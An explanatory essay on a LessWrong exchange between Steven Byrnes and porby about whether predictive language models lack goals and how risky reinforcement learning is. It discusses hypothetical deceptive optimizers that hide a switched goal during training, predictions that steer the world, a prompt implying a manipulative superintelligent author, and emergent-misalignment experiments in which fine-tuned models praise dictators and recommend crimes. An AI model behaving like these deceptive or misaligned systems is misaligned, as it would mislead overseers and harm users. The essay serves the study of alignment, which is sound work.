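# Steven Byrnes and porby on whether predictor models lack goals and can be safely conditioned

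## What did Byrnes and porby disagree about?

Steven Byrnes and porby, who both write about AI safety on the online forum LessWrong, disagree about how far the way people train an AI system limits the harm it could do. According to porby, the danger depends on how much freedom training leaves in the search for a solution. Training that rewards only some distant success leaves a lot of freedom and may produce a solution nobody wanted, while training a model to predict text leaves very little. So porby expects a pure predictor to have no goals in the outside world, and expects that people can use its abilities safely by choosing the text they give it to continue. Byrnes objects to what this implies about training methods between those extremes. He thinks a method can have enough guidance to work well in practice and still find strategies its programmers never imagined. If he is right, the fact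 that wholly unguided training fails is little reason to think that training that works is safe.

Byrnes works on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that could do most of what human minds do, focusing on the brain's algorithms. In the Future of Life Institute podcast *Brain-like AGI and why it's Dangerous (with Steven Byrnes)* (2025), he discussed why brain-inspired designs might be the most plausible route to such AI. The work of porby concerns predictors and corrigibility, meaning an AI's acceptance of correction and shutdown. In a contest on corrigibility, porby's essay *Using predictors in corrigible systems* (2023) won an honorable mention. It proposed a conventional software system that uses a predictor for whatever it can't do itself.

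### The record of the exchange

Byrnes and porby never held a formal debate. The fullest statement of porby's position is *FAQ: What the heck is goal agnosticism?*, posted on 8 October 2023. In it, porby answers 38 questions from an imaginary and fairly hostile interrogator, and Byrnes plays no part. Porby uses "goal agnostic" to describe a system that has no unconditional preferences about the outside world and almost never acts as a dangerous optimizer by default.

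Byrnes joined the discussion seven months later, in response to a LessWrong post by Chris Leong. On 5 May 2024, in *Does reducing the amount of RL for a given capability level make AI safer?*, Leong raised a suggestion he had heard from others: that much of the danger of powerful AI comes from reinforcement learning (RL), in which a system tries things out and training strengthens whatever earns a reward. Such training will strengthen deception as readily as honest work if deception succeeds. Leong wondered whether developers should therefore reach any given level of ability with as little RL as they can. porby wrote one of three answers. Byrnes questioned it in three comments, and porby replied three times. Byrnes also wrote one comment in the thread to John Wentworth, another AI safety researcher.

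The thread is about RL. Byrnes does not argue in it that predictors have goals, and he says little about language models, only that one can plausibly guess that an untuned model will continue a prompt resembling ordinary internet text in the ordinary way. His other writing is consistent with this. In a separate comment, he considered whether a scheming agent might form inside a world model, the part of an AI system that learns to represent and predict its surroundings. He called the scenario exotic and rated the risk as very low for the kind of system under discussion there. He was more worried about a much plainer failure, in which the planner, the value function and every other part do their jobs, and the system as a whole arrives at a plan to wipe out humanity. Two years after the thread, in *RL & search is a terrifying way to build AGI (an FAQ)* (2026), Byrnes wrote that algorithms that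 choose actions by RL and search would tend to produce ruthless AGI. He did not extend this claim to today's language models, which he said do not primarily work that way.

Byrnes and porby therefore agree on more than readers might expect, but they dispute how far porby's reassurance extends. To follow the dispute, a reader needs to understand what predictive training and RL each require of a model. Chess, an example porby also uses, illustrates both.

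### Predicting a chess game

A language model handles text as a stream of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In pretraining, the first stage of building one, the model receives a stretch of existing text and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Byrnes describes the machinery plainly. The network's weights store what the model has learned, a forward pass queries that store, and an algorithm called backpropagation works out how to change the weights. The size and direction of the change depend on the predictive loss, a penalty for having given low probability to the token that actually came next:

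loss = −log₂ P(next token | text so far)

If the model gives the right token a probability of 1/2, the loss is 1 bit. If the probability is 1/16, the loss is 4 bits, and if it is 1/1000, the loss is about 10 bits. The loss for a document is the sum of the losses for its tokens.

Now suppose the document is the record of a chess game, with the players' ratings at the top and the moves below, and for simplicity each move is one token. In one position, capturing a pawn loses the game, but 30% of players at the listed rating capture it anyway. A model that gives the capture a probability of 0.3 will have an average loss of about 0.88 bits on that move, the lowest possible. A model that gives it a probability of 0.01, as if predicting a strong player's move, will average about 2 bits. Predictive loss rewards the model for matching the moves that people of this strength make, including their blunders,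 and penalizes it for predicting either stronger or weaker play.

This happens at every token. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* gives an upper limit on how much a model can learn from each one. GPT-3 had about 50,000 distinct tokens and GPT-4 about 100,000, and picking out one of them takes about 16 bits of information. Once a model has learned how common each token is, the figure falls to about 11 bits, and it falls further as the model improves. Even so, training on a single game record corrects the model dozens of times, each time at a specific place in the text.

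### Conditioning

After training, someone can give the model an unfinished game and have it write the rest. The model gives probabilities for the next move, and the program picks a move according to them, adds it to the record and repeats. Everything in the prompt narrows what is likely to follow, which is what porby means by conditioning. Ratings of 2700 at the top make strong moves likely, and ratings of 1100 make weak ones likely. Without ratings, the quality of the opening moves provides much of the same information.

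Playing at the level a prompt implies is different from playing as well as possible. A model that continues a game between two beginners with brilliant moves has made a bad prediction. Even when a prompt calls for strong play, porby doubts in the *FAQ* that a deep desire to win is the simplest description of the resulting player. To porby, something like "an oddly shaped machine trying to reproduce a chess game log" seems closer.

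*Using predictors in corrigible systems* also describes a way to set the level with a number instead of words. A model called a decision transformer receives the game so far and a number representing the reward still to come. In chess, that number works as a skill setting. The model has seen play of many strengths during training and can reproduce any of them. According to porby, it can also go slightly beyond the best play it has seen, because it has learned what separates better play from worse.

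More controversially, porby also counts some fine-tuning, meaning further training of a finished model, as conditioning. The *FAQ* describes a second predictor that learns from the outputs of a first one that has been instructed to play strong chess. If the training data also cover a wide range of other subjects, with normal continuations for each, the second model learns a subset of what the first could already do, much as if the chess instruction were permanently in the prompt. If the data contain only chess, they don't constrain how the model responds to other inputs, and it has more room to develop preferences that no prompt elicited. Even then porby would not expect a chess-obsessed maximizer, since the second model is still imitating. But in this example the reassurance depends on the breadth of the data as well as the type of training, which is easy to forget when people speak of "predictors"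 in general.

### Simulator and simulacrum

A model that writes out a grandmaster's moves seems to have the goal of winning, at least during the game. The usual explanation comes from "Simulators", a September 2022 post by the pseudonymous writer janus. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Janus' Simulators*, AI theorists spent the 2010s comparing the safety of imagined designs, such as the oracle, which answers questions, and janus argued that models like GPT fitted none of them. On janus's account, the trained model is a simulator, and a character or process it produces under a particular prompt is a simulacrum.

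The chess record contains two simulacra, White and Black, and each one's moves make sense as attempts to beat the other. The single network that produces both cannot sensibly have both players' aims at once, and its training loss doesn't favor a win for either side. With a different prompt, the same weights will write out a beginner's game or a recipe.

The distinction matters most for instrumental behavior, meaning action taken because it helps reach a further goal. Suppose White gives up the queen on move 20 to force checkmate on move 24. The sacrifice is instrumental, and the goal behind it belongs to the simulated player. In *Using predictors in corrigible systems*, porby separates this behavior, which appears in the sequence of outputs, from instrumental behavior by the model itself, which would have to appear as a bias in the model's probabilities. For instance, a model that aimed to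 predict the whole game well might assign too high a probability to a queen exchange on move 20 because simpler positions are easier to predict, even though players like these seldom exchange there. This is roughly how a predictor with a goal of its own would behave, and porby's case depends on training not producing one.

A skeptic can reply that the human loses the game regardless of which entity wanted to win. The *FAQ* grants that the visible result may be the same, but compares two systems. One is a predictor prompted to continue a game at a superhuman rating. The other is a machine with unlimited computing power that searches every possible course of action for the one least likely to end in a loss to a human, with no other considerations. Both will beat their human opponents, but the second may also do much more, since nothing confines its search to the board. The *FAQ*'s interrogator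 calls it a "world-eating chess AI". porby concedes that someone with the same computing power could get an ideal predictor to write out the same catastrophic actions, but someone would have to steer it there, whereas the searching machine heads that way as soon as it starts. The argument therefore concerns default behavior and offers no protection against a user who asks for the wrong thing.

### Sparse and dense reward

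RL can teach a program chess without any game records. The program plays, is rewarded according to the outcome, and training makes the choices that led to reward more likely. If the only reward is for the final result (a win, draw or loss), the program gets at most about 1.6 bits of information per game about all the moves it made. Researchers call such a reward sparse. A dense reward arrives at nearly every step, as it would if a strong player graded each move.

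The *FAQ* uses a simulated two-legged figure that has to cover some ground to show how the difference affects behavior. Under the sparse scheme, the figure gets 100 points if it reaches a certain distance at any time during the trial, and otherwise nothing. Under the dense scheme, every action earns partial credit based on its resemblance to recorded human movement, its energy use, which body parts touch the ground and the forces involved, plus a little for each bit of progress. Training on the dense scheme should produce recognizable walking. The sparse scheme doesn't specify how the figure should move, so it could earn the 100 points by flopping along like a fish or by exploiting a simulation bug that launches it sideways at Mach 7.

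The sparse scheme would also probably never work, which porby thinks is just as important a drawback. A figure that starts with random movements hardly ever reaches the target, and until it does, training has nothing to strengthen. So the constraints that make behavior predictable also make learning possible, and porby takes some comfort from this, because the most alarming kind of training is also the least practical.

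RL does not have to be sparse. As porby points out in the *FAQ* and again in answer to Leong, RL with a suitable reward could adjust a model in much the same way as predictive training does. The argument therefore depends less on whether a method is called RL than on how much guidance the search receives from its rewards, its examples, its model of the environment or anything else. Chess programs that learn by playing and planning, such as Google DeepMind's MuZero, are a difficult case because they have enough structure to train successfully, yet they play moves that nobody could have predicted by reading their source code. porby emphasizes that the structure of the game keeps such a program's search within chess. Byrnes asks what would constrain the search if the program could learn a model of anything in the world, including itself.

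## Why does porby think predictors lack goals and can be safely conditioned?

Predictors that lack goals could still be unsafe to use, so porby needs separate arguments that they lack goals and that people can use them safely. Later experiments cast more doubt on the second claim.

### What "goal agnostic" means

porby's definition in the *FAQ* combines a condition on preferences with a condition on probability. Having no unconditional preferences about the outside world means that the system's preferences concern only which output to give for which input. In addition, a random sample of its behavior must have a negligible chance of being a capable, dangerous optimizer that resists correction. By "negligible" porby means far less than 0.1%, something closer to the chance of guessing a block of text from its cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint that reveals almost nothing about the text.

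A system with an ordinary goal, such as getting money, has a reason to change the world until it achieves that goal. An ideal predictor's preferences are about its outputs. It can describe a person getting rich or going broke equally easily, and once it has given the right output for its input, it has nothing left to pursue.

porby uses an imaginary machine to show why the condition on preferences is too weak by itself. The machine contains two programs and a switch. InertBot does nothing, and DevilBot outputs whatever will lead to the worst possible outcome. The machine as a whole has no unconditional preferences, because what it pursues depends on the switch, so it passes. But one of its two settings is a disaster, and DevilBot probably won't let anyone flip the switch back. The condition on probability excludes this machine. porby compares a broadly trained language model to a switch with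 10^500 positions, only one of which is DevilBot.

But the odds of hitting DevilBot by chance don't measure how close it is to the settings people want. porby acknowledges that the definition sets no minimum difficulty for specifying a dangerous agent.

### How training makes preferences conditional

To explain why training would produce such a system, porby imagines a predictor that learns from the games of one chess player and one antichess player. In antichess, a player wins by losing all their pieces, so throwing away the queen can be a good move, though it is usually a terrible one in chess. If the antichess player's preferences leak into the model's predictions for ordinary chess, the model gives too much probability to moves that throw away the queen. The chess player in the recorded game kept the queen, so training weakens the leaked preference in that context. When the model correctly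 predicts a giveaway in an antichess game, training strengthens the preference there. Eventually the preference for losing pieces affects the model's predictions only in antichess games.

Two players might still share some preference, and the model could keep that preference unconditionally because it would never cause a bad prediction. So porby adds Go players to the training data, then every other game at every level of skill, then all other human writing, computer programs and logs of physical experiments. Each addition leaves fewer preferences shared by everything in the data, and porby thinks effectively none remain if the training set is broad enough. Porby accepts that, by the same reasoning, a model trained to predict one particular human perfectly would not be goal agnostic.

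A model might also come out of training slightly short of this ideal, then resolve its inconsistent preferences into a consistent goal. porby considered this possibility in a June 2023 post, *One path to coherence*. An agent that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A can settle on one ranking, or it can make each preference depend on the context. A predictor already has countless preferences that depend on context, and a fixed goal would clash with many of them, so porby expects the context-dependent solution. porby says in a footnote that this is not an argument that training reaches the ideal in the first place.

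### Shading a prediction

Perhaps a predictor could acquire a goal about prediction itself. Recall the model that exaggerates the chance of a queen exchange because simpler positions are easier to predict. Say players at this level exchange queens in 30% of such positions, and the model puts the figure at 40%. Measured in nats, the unit that natural logarithms give (one nat is about 1.44 bits), its expected loss rises:

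accurate: −0.7 ln 0.7 − 0.3 ln 0.3 ≈ 0.611

shaded: −0.7 ln 0.6 − 0.3 ln 0.4 ≈ 0.632

The extra 0.02 nats of loss would be worthwhile only if later moves became easier to predict. In pretraining they can't, because the game is already over, and the model's prediction can't change the next move in the text or simplify the positions that follow. Training therefore penalizes the shading and never rewards it. According to porby, a reward for the total number of correct predictions over an episode would be different, since it would allow a model to sacrifice one prediction to improve others.

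The penalty shrinks quickly as the bias gets smaller. Raising the 30% to 31% adds a penalty of only about 0.0002 nats, so training only weakly discourages very small biases. In a footnote to another post, *instrumentality makes agents agenty*, porby also concedes that if training credits later rewards to earlier tokens, a fixed text reduces but doesn't eliminate the room for worsening an early prediction to help later ones.

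### Hidden optimizers, unfamiliar inputs and self-fulfilling predictions

An optimizer with its own goal could form inside the network and predict accurately during training only to avoid being changed. Predictive loss might not reveal this, since the network's loss could be as low as that of a model without such a goal. porby grants that a network could be arranged like this but doubts that training would find the arrangement. In the most plausible route porby can think of, a general-purpose search procedure turns out to be an excellent way to predict, and most of the network's predictions come to rely on it. The procedure becomes capable enough to recognize training. Its target then switches from predicting the text to some other goal, which it hides by continuing to predict well, and the switch happens too fast for training to reverse.

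porby strongly doubts that training would converge on a search procedure so easy to redirect, or that the switch could be so fast. The optimizer would also have to predict as well as before while doing a harder job. And any stray goal that appeared before the model was able to hide it would have made predictions worse, so training would have removed it.

In *Conditioning Predictive Models*, Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023) also think that predictive training is relatively unlikely to produce deception, but for a different reason. Deception has an advantage when the intended goal is complicated. "Satisfy human preferences" takes a lot of information to encode, and a model might need less if it had a simple goal of its own and worked out that cooperating during training would serve it. Prediction is a very simple goal for a model that already understands the world, so deception saves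 little information. However, they acknowledge that the model also needs some idea of how events in the world become the data it predicts, and "do whatever gets the most power" might be a compact way to specify this. They hope that interpretability, the study of what happens inside a network, can provide assurance against this.

porby's confidence depends on architecture as well. The *FAQ* describes an absurd predictor that contains a whole simulated world, in which a hero spends years on a quest to fetch each prediction. It could have the same loss function as a language model, yet offer plenty of room for goals to develop. porby thinks that current language models have little such room between input and output.

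A separate problem is that predictive loss doesn't constrain what a model does with inputs unlike anything in the training data. For these inputs, porby forecasts mostly noise, with scattered regions where some sort of agent appears, and sees no reason for those agents to share a goal unless a hidden optimizer is behind them all. In *Implied "utilities" of simulators are broad, dense, and shallow*, porby similarly predicts nonsense rather than competent pursuit of the wrong goal, and asks people to test this prediction.

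The argument is weakest for predictions that influence what they predict, because the text is then no longer fixed. Hubinger and colleagues give the example of a stock forecast that investors act on, where predicting a fall causes a sell-off. Suppose that forecasting either a fall or a rise with 90% confidence makes that outcome 90% likely. Either forecast then has an expected loss of 0.325 nats, compared with 0.693 for a forecast of even odds. Selecting for accuracy therefore favors a self-fulfilling forecast, but not specifically the one that is better for people. Hubinger and colleagues worry that a model choosing forecasts for their accuracy would steer toward highly predictable worlds, and point out that live humans are harder to predict than dead ones. Pretraining doesn't determine how a model will behave in these cases, because the model's outputs never affected its training text.

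porby replies that even a short prompt carries a lot of information, which usually narrows the possible answers. Models given different prompts will also tend to settle on different self-fulfilling predictions, so a model would already need a strong bent toward harm to pick harmful ones consistently. But porby admits that the loss function doesn't oppose a self-fulfilling prophecy that is among the most accurate options, and recommends constraining such predictions in some other way. The ideal predictor has no preference among them only because porby defines it that way.

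porby has no proof that training will produce a goal agnostic model, and counts whether current systems are goal agnostic among the open questions. Small experiments can't establish that future models will lack goals, though porby says that evidence of goals where the theory predicts none would be "a huge update". Even so, porby was about 90% confident in 2023 that reality would turn out closer to these expectations than to the imaginary critic's, assuming that AI development stayed on its most likely path.

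### Directing a model that can play any character

The pressures that keep a model a predictor don't apply to the characters it plays, and porby thinks optimizing a character hard without extreme care would probably end badly. The plan is to avoid asking for anything extreme and to rely on the model's understanding of people to fill in what a request leaves out.

In *Using predictors in corrigible systems*, porby suggests labeling training examples separately for qualities such as niceness and correctness, so that users could later set each one as they liked. In porby's invented example, a model set to 0.9 for niceness and 0.05 for correctness is asked why dolphins have no technology. It might give a friendly explanation that dolphins do have thumbs, inside their flippers, but can't swim. If training combined both qualities into one score, a model could trade correctness for niceness without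 anyone noticing. Developers could also train a model to treat a single label as equivalent to a 30,000-token prompt of instructions and examples.

An ideal predictor does not have the goal of making its character succeed, so it has no reason to disguise its internal computations. porby thinks this would give interpretability tools a chance to detect a harmful plan and let fairly simple automatic monitors halt the system without having to outwit it.

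Harm is still possible under this view. porby's claim is about how much has to go wrong first, which a comment under the *FAQ* explains in terms of information. If a developer tries to specify behavior A, the result can be behavior B only if the specification allows B, and is likely to be B only if the specification implies it. Most mistakes therefore produce something useless. porby agrees that crude bad behavior is easy to get by accident, and mentions Sydney, the early version of Microsoft's Bing chatbot that became hostile to some users. But porby argues that a competent agent that pursues its own aims against its user's wishes takes much more information to specify, so getting one by accident usually takes more mistakes. porby expects minor failures to come first and frighten irresponsible companies into taking some care.

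In 2023, porby estimated a roughly 70% chance both that some roughly goal agnostic designs would let people use strongly superhuman abilities productively without immediate disaster, and that industry would tend toward such systems. porby concedes that goal agnosticism does nothing by itself to prevent deliberate misuse, and would treat the core abilities of a strong system as riskier than nuclear weapons. In the comments, porby put the chance of an AI catastrophe at about 30% and attributed 75–80% of that risk to misuse.

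### When a good request implies a dangerous author

Hubinger and colleagues use another chess example to argue that asking a predictor for excellent work can itself suggest a dangerous source. In 1990, an exceptionally strong game had most likely been played by exceptional humans, but by 2022 it had almost certainly been played by a computer. A good predictor should make the same sort of inference about other work.

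Suppose a user prompts a model with the title page of a complete solution to AI safety. The model assigns a 1% chance that a deceptive superintelligence already exists and would certainly publish such a document to manipulate its readers, and a 0.1% chance that humans wrote one. The superintelligence is then ten times as likely to be the author, so the model will usually write what it predicts a deceptive superintelligence would write. This can happen even if the user requested nothing harmful and the model has no goals of its own. The model doesn't need to be superintelligent either, because even a rough imitation of such an author could be dangerous.

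Hubinger and colleagues consider several remedies, such as describing a world where a disaster has destroyed the factories that make computer chips. But users can give a model only observations, and a superintelligence could have faked those. Another option is to ask for less advanced work. Hubinger and colleagues consider careful conditioning the safest known way to get human-level and slightly superhuman work out of language models, but don't expect it to be safe for anything beyond what some conceivable human society could produce. porby's 70% estimate was for strongly superhuman abilities, so porby is considerably more optimistic about the abilities that conditioning can safely elicit.

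### Emergent misalignment

Experiments have since shown that fine-tuning can produce a harmful character that nobody asked for. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o to write code with security flaws in response to prompts that didn't request any. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, describes how a model trained on 6,000 examples of insecure code would praise dictators and recommend crimes when answering questions unrelated to code. Researchers call this effect emergent misalignment. Misaligned answers made up 20% of samples on eight selected questions and 6% on 48 questions fixed in advance. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) recounts that training on secure code did not have this effect, nor did training on insecure code with an educational purpose.

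The educational comparison matters most for porby's argument, because the code was nearly identical and only the apparent intention changed. One explanation, which Nadaf calls the inference account, is that the model treats its training data as evidence about the author. Someone who secretly puts flaws in other people's code is probably untrustworthy in general, and the model applies that conclusion to every subject. This account is close to porby's idea of fine-tuning as conditioning.

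Nadaf tested the explanation on a model with 14 billion parameters. He first identified internal activity that distinguishes a reckless speaker from a careful one. Blocking that activity throughout fine-tuning cut the rate of misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, and adding it to a model without the harmful fine-tuning raised the rate to as much as 45.4%. However, the blocking also eliminated the narrow behavior the fine-tuning was supposed to teach. In this model, training on insecure code also didn't produce more misaligned answers than training on the educational version. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) describes the reason for such broad generalization as still an open question.

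Researchers also disagree about how reliable the effect is. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, reproduced it in GPT-4o, then fine-tuned 12 open models on secure and insecure code, with two training runs for each. The models then completed 240 neutral sentences. Asked to complete one about what the speaker would do after a betrayal, a model trained on secure code wrote "end the friendship", while the version trained on insecure code described threatening the person with a gun. Only two of the 12 models became more misaligned in both runs. In five of the seven affected runs, stopping training early avoided the problem while keeping at least 90% of the coding skill.

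Reckless medical advice had a much stronger effect, making all 12 models misaligned, and stopping training early never prevented this without losing more than 10% of what the training taught. That result is less surprising, since bad medical advice is already close to the questions about harm and safety that the researchers used to measure misalignment. Risky financial data also had a large effect in *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), where fine-tuning a Llama model on it raised the rate of misaligned answers from zero to 40.7%. But *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) showed that the effect is sensitive to seemingly minor properties of the training data, and that differences in response length largely explained why a few good examples had seemed to cure it.

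These results don't show that a pure predictor has goals. GPT-4o had already been trained further as an assistant, and two pretrained-only models in Schreiber and Goldstein's study each showed the effect in just one of two runs. The tests also measured what models wrote in short answers, not whether they could carry out a long plan against their users. porby had already accepted that crude bad behavior is easy to produce by accident.

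But the results weaken the reassurance porby draws from the information argument. On the inference account, the insecure code implied a malicious author, even though a developer who wanted only flawed code might never have thought of it that way. It took only one badly chosen dataset, not a series of mistakes. Developers therefore can't tell how much harm a specification implies just from what they meant by it. Schreiber and Goldstein also found that larger models were more susceptible (a correlation of 0.67), and only models with more than 200 billion parameters showed the effect consistently. porby expects stronger predictors to be better at working out what people mean. If the inference account is right, the same ability could make them more likely to pick up implications that nobody intended.

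## What did Byrnes object, and how did porby reply?

porby's case for predictors depends on how tightly predictive loss constrains a model. In answering Leong's question in May 2024, porby applied the same reasoning to RL, and Byrnes questioned whether it carries over.

### A mountain 15 kilometers away

porby's answer compares two ways to reward a two-legged walker for climbing a mountain 15 kilometers to the east. Under one, the walker earns nothing until it has climbed the mountain. Under the other, it earns a reward at every step, and even a slightly misplaced toe affects the score. As with the simulated figure in the *FAQ*, the step-by-step reward makes training easier and leaves less room for strange results. Every method of getting up the mountain earns the same distant reward, so someone who knows only that training on it succeeded should expect almost any of them. The more an environment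 permits, the wider the range, and this is where porby thinks the "spookiness" of RL comes from.

porby again adds that such training almost never succeeds unless the environment's structure, shaped rewards or something else guides the search. Some rough arithmetic shows why. Fifteen kilometers is about 20,000 steps. A walker with a 99.9% chance of staying upright at each step would complete the journey about once in 500 million attempts, and one that moved its legs at random would do far worse. In the simplest RL methods, each adjustment to the model is proportional to the reward:

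adjustment ∝ reward × (direction that makes the actions just taken more likely)

As long as the reward is zero, the adjustment is zero too, and the walker learns nothing from falling over.

In a footnote, porby imagines a machine that would need no guidance. It would list every possible policy (a rule for choosing actions) and keep the one that earned the most reward. According to porby, this would work and also cause "infinite cosmic horror". Nobody could build it, because there are about 10^301 possible policies of just 1,000 bits.

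porby concludes that the RL people can actually use stays well away from this extreme. When RL seems to learn from a sparse reward, porby thinks that a lot of hidden structure is helping it, such as a powerful world model. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which developers use to turn language models into assistants, is an even milder case. On porby's account, it mostly etches a condition into a predictor that already has the necessary machinery. porby also sees less risk in RL that learns from a fixed set of data, because the system can't explore by generating new experience. So porby would not ban RL, but would be careful about what it reinforces.

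One reader took this to mean that most applications already use only a little RL, and wondered if using even less would be safer. porby agreed that finding an equally good method without RL would often mean developers understood the problem better, but warned that a replacement could be worse in ways that are hard to notice.

### Is MuZero an exception?

Byrnes asked whether porby's quotation marks around "RL" in the remark on world models meant that model-based RL, such as MuZero, was not really RL. He had always considered it a central type of RL.

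MuZero is a good test of porby's argument because it learns from a sparse reward and became superhuman at Go, chess and shogi. *What model does MuZero learn?* (2023) describes how it differs from its predecessor, AlphaZero. Both programs search ahead through possible continuations, using one network to suggest moves and another to estimate how good each position is. AlphaZero searches with a correct model of the game supplied by its programmers, while MuZero learns its own model along with the two networks. In chess, the reward comes only at the end of the game, but the search gives MuZero training targets at every move.

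porby agreed that MuZero is RL. The quotation marks meant only that the category is so broad that belonging to it says little about what to expect. What matters to porby is how far the optimizer can roam in ways that conflict with what its designers intended. MuZero can explore superhuman play, but the structure of the game and the way the program models it guide that exploration. porby was therefore confident that it would not wander off and become a general superintelligence with strong preferences about paperclips, a stock example of a pointless goal.

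John Wentworth took a more extreme view of the terminology. He held that model-based RL either is not RL at all or belongs to a category too broad to be useful.

### What makes RL hard to predict

In reply to Wentworth, Byrnes gave a loose definition of his own. He uses the term RL for situations with three features:

- The AI's outputs can be better or worse.
- Nobody has the right answer for any particular output, even afterward.
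- The system therefore has to explore, and then exploit what it finds.

Suppose a chess program loses a game. The result shows that it went wrong somewhere, but not which move it should have played on turn 23. The program has to try different moves and see how they turn out. In predictive training, by contrast, the text contains the token that came next. By this definition, MuZero is a central example of RL, but a language model with only predictive training and an image classifier trained on labeled photographs don't count as RL. Byrnes thinks developers will face all three conditions if they want an AI to control a body after an unexpected injury, write mathematical proofs, design chips or found companies.

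This is also why he thinks the behavior of RL systems is harder to foresee. People can roughly foresee a predictor's output from the text that supplies its right answers, at least when the prompt resembles that text. Byrnes concedes that unfamiliar prompts make this harder, but he thinks the difficulty is tiny compared with foreseeing the moves of AlphaZero or AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the strategy game StarCraft II. He says people are "almost completely in the dark" about how those programs will play once a position is at all complicated. He asks readers to imagine the same uncertainty about a human-level AI acting in the real world.

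"Almost completely" is a little strong for chess, because a good player can guess many of AlphaZero's moves, such as an obvious recapture. But those guesses rely more on knowledge of chess than on knowledge of the training, and knowledge of chess helps least when the program finds a move that people would miss.

The definition also shows that some of the disagreement is about words. If a reward scores every placement of the walker's toes against recordings of people, each output has a right answer. porby would call this well-behaved RL and Byrnes would hardly call it RL at all, but both would expect it to produce recognizable walking.

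Byrnes claimed that an AGI built mainly on RL would need different approaches to safety from those for language models. He did not say that RL-based AI would doom humanity. He also thought that using vastly more RL on language models than the RLHF of 2024 would raise new and concerning problems. Elsewhere in the discussion, when someone had trouble finding arguments that RL was particularly dangerous, Byrnes said he sometimes made claims along those lines.

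### Future methods and the meaning of guidance

Byrnes asked whether porby's reassurance about MuZero would still hold for a model-based system that could learn about any aspect of the world, including itself. porby had claimed that sparse rewards almost never work, and Byrnes wanted that claim limited to currently known techniques. He suggested that future systems might be better at building world models automatically, and might work out useful intermediate rewards from an arbitrary reward. An AI could then find unexpected solutions to hard problems without people guiding it at each stage.

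Suppose the walker learns that getting closer to the mountain usually comes before climbing it, and begins to reward itself for each kilometer it gets closer. Training can then work, because the walker no longer has to succeed by luck. But the rewards don't specify walking, so it could also earn them by crawling or exploiting a bug.

porby replied that the original claim still applied, because it was only about training without guidance. Automatic world models and self-generated rewards are forms of guidance. porby was not denying that RL could reach extreme capability in an open-ended environment, only that a system of this kind would be searching without constraint. For example, a strong future language model might direct the exploration. The resulting system could be superhuman in open-ended domains, but porby thought people could make much better guesses about where its training was heading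 than they could about the machine that tries every policy. porby placed that machine at one end of a spectrum and predictive training at the other. MuZero is somewhere in between, and porby argued that even its more open-ended successors would be closer to predictive training.

This reply makes porby's claim hard to refute but less informative. If whatever makes sparse rewards work counts as guidance, no future method could be a counterexample, and nobody can use the claim to judge how dangerous a particular method is. porby's statement that people could make better guesses is more informative, but the comparison is with a machine that considers every possible policy. A method could be far more predictable than that machine and still be too unpredictable to use safely.

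Guidance can also make training work without making the result resemble what people had in mind. The step-by-step reward for climbing the mountain does both, because it gives the walker constant feedback and penalizes odd movements. MuZero's search gives constant feedback about which moves are better, but doesn't favor moves a human would expect. porby's argument is most reassuring when the same guidance does both, and Byrnes was asking about systems in which it might not.

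porby had recognized a version of this problem seven months earlier. In a footnote to the *FAQ*, porby wrote that RL with distant, sparse rewards tends to fail from scratch but succeeds more often when it starts with a highly capable model. porby called this an area of increased risk and was unsure how far developers could push it before things went wrong. The footnote does say that such training would probably become useless before it became dangerous. Still, the capable model that makes RL more predictable in porby's reply to Byrnes also makes risky training more practical in the footnote.

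### Enough structure to work, enough freedom to surprise

In his last comment to porby, Byrnes agreed that an extremely structured optimizer will work and that people can partly guess its strategies. He also agreed that an extremely unstructured one won't work in practice, though its strategies would be hard to guess if it did. But he saw no reason why a method in between couldn't have enough structure to work well and enough freedom to find solutions very different from anything its programmers imagined.

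One of his examples was MuZero. Nobody can read its source code and tell what chess strategies it will use after training, except that they will probably help it win. His other example was human civilization. He doubted that anyone could study the architecture of the human brain and the signals it learns from, and predict that humans would invent nuclear weapons.

MuZero shows that Byrnes is right about board games, where surprising strategies do no harm because they consist entirely of legal moves. The example of civilization extends his point to the open world, but the comparison is looser because many people contributed to nuclear weapons over generations, using writing, institutions and earlier discoveries. Some of the unpredictability surely came from this history as well as from how individual brains learn. The general direction was arguably foreseeable, since intelligent animals that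 fight each other will probably build increasingly powerful weapons, but nobody could have known from such a vague forecast which weapons to prepare for.

porby's own view of evolution fits well with Byrnes's example. In the comments under the *FAQ*, porby described natural selection as RL with a sparse and distant reward, and said it was unsurprising that humans do not single-mindedly maximize the spread of their genes, because the process constrained them so little. Byrnes was writing about how brains learn rather than how they evolved, but in both cases a process that worked led to results that its reward alone would not have suggested.

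### porby's six closing claims

porby answered, "I don't disagree", and ended the exchange with six claims:

1. Calling a method RL does not settle how risky it is. The relevant question is how much space the optimizer has to roam.
2. Methods like MuZero can explore more than RLHF as developers were using it in 2024. Improved versions in more general environments could do surprising things, which makes them more concerning in a fully open-ended environment.
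3. These methods are still very far from trying every policy, and the difference matters a lot in practice.
4. To use a technique safely, people need to understand the scope of its optimization. This does not mean knowing which strategies it will find. MuZero finds unforeseen strategies, but people can reasonably say that in its original form and application it will not be deceptively aligned, meaning that it will not appear to serve its task while pursuing something else.
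5. Some applications of practical, RL-like algorithms are unsafe or unwise.
6. Other applications are safe.

porby had conceded a good deal by this point. In the first reply to Byrnes, MuZero was a reason for confidence. By the end, porby agreed that more general versions of it would be a greater concern. porby said these six claims were consistent with each other, and they are, but a reader of the original answer could easily have come away thinking that any RL that worked was too constrained to be very dangerous. Byrnes's questions made it clear that porby was not claiming this.

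Byrnes conceded less than porby because his claims had been narrower. He accepted porby's description of the two extremes and never said that all RL was unsafe. They still disagreed about how reassuring it was that practical methods are far from a search through every policy. Neither proposed a way to measure that distance or said how much would be enough.

### Is scope enough in the open world?

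Understanding the scope of MuZero's optimization is reassuring because its outputs are moves in a game. According to *What model does MuZero learn?*, MuZero's model is trained only on aspects of the task that affect value and does not have to reconstruct what the program observes. In chess, those aspects are all part of the game. The model does not need to represent the programmers, the computer it runs on or the fact that it is in training, and it would need some understanding of these things to deceive anyone. People can know this without knowing which openings MuZero will play.

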